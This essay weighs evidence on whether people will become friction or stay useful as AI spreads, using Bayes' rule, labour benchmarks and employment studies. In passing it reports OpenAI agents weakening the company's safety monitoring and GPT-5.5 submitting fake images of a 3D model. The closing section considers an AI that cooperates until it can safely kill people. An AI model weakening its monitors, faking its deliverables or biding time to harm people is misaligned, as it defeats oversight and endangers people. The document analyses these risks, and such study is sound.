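An observation helps to tell whether people will become friction or stay useful only if it is more likely in one of those futures than in the other. Much of the evidence doesn't meet this condition. Robots improve, companies cut jobs and models pass harder tests in both futures. An AI system that buys up land and energy without breaking a contract might also look much the same in either one for years.

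Suppose someone puts the odds that people will become friction in most kinds of work at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the odds after a new observation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if people become friction ÷ chance if they stay useful)

With invented chances, two observations would have very different effects:

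| Observation | Chance if people become friction | Chance if they stay useful | New odds | New probability of friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment falls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 4 | about 29% |
| AI alone beats people with AI on open-ended work in many sectors | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 to 4 | about 64% |

Falling employment is only weak evidence that people have become friction, because useful people can lose their jobs too. If software makes each support agent 25% more productive and the number of calls stays the same, a firm needs 20% fewer agents, even though each one now does more. It would be much stronger evidence if AI did better without people than with them in many sectors, since that would be unlikely if people were still useful.

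Not observing something also counts as evidence, but only if we would have expected to see it by then. If AI had a 70% chance of beating joint teams by 2035 in the friction future, and 2035 passed without AI doing so, the probability of friction would fall from 20% to about 8%.

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee tried to agree beforehand on what different outcomes would mean for self-sufficient AI. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are. But if a chip factory installed a thousand specialised robot arms, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee expects such robots to need a person beside them. To Lee, fast progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people are still essential.

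Lee also said that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The recent jump in shipments should change his view a little, but probably not much, since few of those robots do industrial work.

### Five things to watch

| Test | If people become friction | If people stay useful | Current reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
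| Removal tests, sector by sector | AI does better alone in one field after another | People keep improving the result, especially where it is hard to check | AI wins alone at chess; few sectors have run the test | Badly organised teams, or a narrow measure of output |
| Demand for human data | Spending dries up as models improve | Spending moves to harder work | AI companies still pay experts | Companies would also pay while experts copied their skills into machines |
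| People needed to run the AI supply chain | The number falls towards zero | It levels off | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | Nobody has counted, and the last few jobs may be the hardest to automate |
| Human checks that no law requires | Companies drop them and results hold up | Companies keep paying for them | Little systematic data | Firms drop useful checks when others bear the losses, and keep useless ones out of habit |
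| Whether AI systems ask for human input when asking is costly | They stop asking | They ask when a person knows something they don't | Agents often wait for people, but mostly in sessions that people run | Developers can train a system to ask, or not to |

A company's decision to keep or drop a voluntary check doesn't always show whether the check is useful. The contract firm in the earlier example dropped a lawyer who was well worth her fee. These decisions are most reliable as evidence when the company pays for its own mistakes, as Zillow did when it overvalued houses.

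It also matters why a company keeps someone. In the scoring system that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose for banks, the loan supervisor stays for legal reasons and the branch adviser stays because of public trust, so only the adviser would clearly keep her role if the law changed. Even a senior role that takes five years' experience scores only 0.56 for unwritten knowledge, below the 0.70 that would be enough on its own to protect the role. The researchers chose the weights by consensus within their laboratory, so another bank could reasonably get different answers.

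The delay to the EU's AI Act offers a natural experiment. The Act won't require companies to have people oversee recruitment software until December 2027. Recording which companies use human oversight anyway, and whether they hire better than those that don't, would help show whether the oversight is useful, although some will only be preparing for the law.

Testing whether an agent asks for help even when asking lowers its score would take an experiment. Researchers could give the agent a series of tasks and deduct 10% of its score each time it asked a person a question. In half the tasks, the files would show that the person had recently spoken to the customer and probably knew something important. In the other half, she would have nothing to add. An agent that asked only in the first half would be treating her as a source of information. If it asked every time, it would probably be following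 a habit from training. If it never asked, even when her answer would have raised its score by far more than 10%, it would be either overconfident or indifferent to what she knew. The researchers would also have to vary whether the agent had reason to think anyone was watching.

### The Remote Labor Index

The closest thing to a broad removal test covers only half of the comparison, because it measures how AI agents do without people but not with them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same brief and files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.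 In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. It earned only 1.2% of the money on offer, so it had succeeded mostly on the cheaper projects.

The scores have since risen fast. The July figures below come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on an update by the Center for AI Safety, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026):

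| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | Other leading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 2.1% (Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 8.3% (Claude Opus 4.8), 6.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 21% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) |

Some of the improvement up to July came from the way the agents worked. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for changes until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

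Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or empty files. A person could have added a lot of value just by opening the files to check them. The second agent matters for the argument about friction because it was doing that checking within nine months.

But the index compares AI alone with people alone, and has no group in which they work together. AI systems could do a great deal unaided whether people become friction or remain useful, so a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is weaker evidence of friction than it looks. At 41.3%, clients would still reject nearly six projects in ten, and someone would have to identify them. The evaluators in 2025 took about 11 minutes to judge work that had taken a professional 29 hours on average. They had the professional's version for comparison,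 so a real client would need longer. Even an hour of checking would be worthwhile if it let the client use the good work and send only the rest to a freelancer.

The projects also came with complete instructions. Mazeika and colleagues asked the freelancers to clarify unclear briefs and left out work that involved talking to clients or being part of a team. So people had already decided what to make and written it down. AI systems may do worse without that help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and none met its standard for an employee.

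### Designing a removal test

Adding a group of people with AI to the index would be fairly easy. It would be harder to test work whose failures show up late and fall on somebody else. Take a charity that advises people in debt. An AI system can read a client's letters, work out a repayment plan and write to her creditors. To find out whether its advisers still help, the charity could run a trial like this:

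1. Former clients decide beforehand what counts as success. They might choose being able to pay the rent, understanding the plan and no longer being afraid to open the post.
2. A computer randomly assigns each of 5,000 willing clients to AI alone or to AI with advisers. If staff chose, they would probably keep the hardest cases for themselves, and the advisers would look worse than they are.
3. Both groups get $60 per client. The AI-alone group can spend all of it on computing, for instance on a second system that checks the first. The other group has to pay its advisers out of the same $60, but can use them however it likes.
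4. Outside experts grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. Someone first puts every plan into the same format, so that the style doesn't give it away.
5. A year later, researchers find out who has kept up the payments, who has lost a home and how each client rates the result on the measures from step 1.

The graders should be people, at least for now. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the Remote Labor Index, the AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times, 新智元 reports. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

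The trial has to be large because serious harm is rare. If 2% of clients came to serious harm with AI alone and 1% with advisers, each group would need about 2,300 clients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If serious harm were a tenth as common in both groups, each would need about 23,500. No trial of this kind could measure the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a century.

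Some clients in the AI-alone group will insist on talking to a person. The charity should let them, but still count them in the AI-alone group, since moving them would leave only the easier cases there. Counting them this way makes the two groups look more alike than they should, but the number of clients who ask for a person is also a useful result.

If the AI did better alone, that would show only that the advisers made things worse in this arrangement, as people have in many experiments. A third group, in which an adviser spends ten minutes on the cases that worry her, would help show whether the advisers were useless or badly used. The AI would also be alone only within the charity, because engineers would still maintain the model and people would still run its power supply. A one-year trial also couldn't show whether the charity would run out of experienced advisers in ten years because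 it had stopped training new ones.

### What a speed measure would find

Now suppose the charity counted only plans per hour. The system writes a plan in ten minutes, and the charity has three safeguards:

| Procedure | Minutes per plan | Plans per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | 10 | 6 |
| Also check that the client can still afford food | 15 | 4 |
| Also phone her to make sure she understands the plan | 30 | 2 |
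| Also ask whether a partner ran up the debt in her name | 40 | 1.5 |

Each safeguard lowers measured output, no matter how much harm it prevents, and dropping all three quadruples output. A charity that used this measure would therefore label all three friction. This result has probability 1 whether people are friction or useful, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds.

Companies already collect figures of this kind. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The agents could have done more. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input.

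Those sessions would run five times as fast if the people were removed and nothing else changed, but that doesn't show that the people are friction. An agent costs very little while it waits, and the answer it is waiting for may be what makes its work worth having. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A bottleneck can be the most valuable part of a process or a pointless delay, and waiting times look the same in both cases.

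### Automated and assisted use

The Anthropic study is more informative about what people now do with AI. Managing agents, which includes monitoring them and building tools to track them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Agents are evidently doing more of the work, but people still direct them in these sessions.

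A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that 192 engineers who adopted agents added much more code than 74 who didn't, and that the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. The engineers didn't adopt agents at random times, so other changes could explain some of the difference. More importantly, the comparison has no group of agents working without people, so it can't show what the people contribute.

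One team at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. When AI took over the writing, the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Someone who expects people to stay useful would predict that move. But Anthropic is growing very fast, and a shrinking company might have let the team go.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, looks beyond a single company. It finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. This fits the idea that AI makes some freelancers more valuable, but clients who ask for AI may have had bigger projects to begin with. The study also covers only work that clients still give to people, so it misses jobs they have handed entirely to ChatGPT.

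### Young workers

Employment data cover far more of the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks young workers through the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. It reported the 16% relative decline in employment that Catalini and colleagues cite, after allowing for what was happening at each firm. In the August 2026 revision, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

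The 16% and 19% come from different calculations, so the difference between them doesn't measure the trend. On the newer basis, the gap was about 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福研究* (2026). The 19% is how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

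The revision found no sign of widespread job losses, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The decline was still concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks. Employment was flat or rising in those where it mostly assists with tasks, especially for experienced workers. This split is the most useful part of the study for telling the two futures apart. It shows AI substituting for workers in some jobs while complementing them in others, but it doesn't show how long a job stays in either group.

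The cause of the gap is still in dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. They caution that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Huxiu adds that the newer results depend more on the choice of statistical model when the analysis controls for each firm's overall hiring.

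In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They compared that summer with earlier ones, and recent graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the conclusion.

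Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu list other recent studies on each side, and Stanford's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites another that finds falling junior employment. But studies of the same decline are not independent evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each of three such studies would raise a probability of 20% to 51%, when all three together might justify little more than the 29% that comes from multiplying once.

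Even a perfect study of this kind would leave a gap in the argument. An employer who stops hiring juniors has decided that they aren't worth their pay, or that AI has made the existing staff productive enough. Neither reason means that output would rise if the juniors worked for free. Garicano mentions research in which AI assistants helped the least experienced customer support agents most, and argues that AI can make beginners better at particular tasks and still reduce the number of jobs for them.

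At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that openings for juniors also plummeted, which suggests that the company hired fewer juniors, rather than the same number among three times as many technical hires.

### Evidence about control and survival

Hiring figures, benchmark scores and removal tests are evidence of whether people still have a place in a process. They are much weaker evidence of who is in control, since people can keep their jobs without having control, and vice versa.

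Evidence about control has to come from attempts to use it. A hospital could tell its scheduling system to prioritise short waits for frail patients over full operating theatres, then check a month later whether the waits had changed. Switching the system off for a weekend would be a less useful test, because staff who couldn't cope without the software might still control it fully, just as people depend on lifts they fully control. The case of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring is also evidence about control, whatever happens to jobs at OpenAI.

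Evidence about whether AI systems would kill people or leave them to die is the hardest to get in time. A system that still needed people, or expected to lose a fight, would have reason to cooperate even if it planned to remove them later. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular system would kill people once it safely could. Suppose also that ten peaceful years are certain if the system would never kill people, and 95% likely if it is waiting for a better opportunity. After those ten years, the probability that it would kill people would still be about 19%.

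The number of people needed to run the AI supply chain could give some warning, because a system whose goals depend on it continuing to run has a strong reason not to kill everyone before that number reaches zero. But the number only shows whether a system could keep running without people, and doesn't measure the system's goals.

The number of people the supply chain needs might stay in the millions until shortly before it falls to zero, which would make it of little use as a warning. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might develop self-copying microscopic machines instead of robots and chip factories, and she finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Tracking robots and chip factories would give no warning of such machines.
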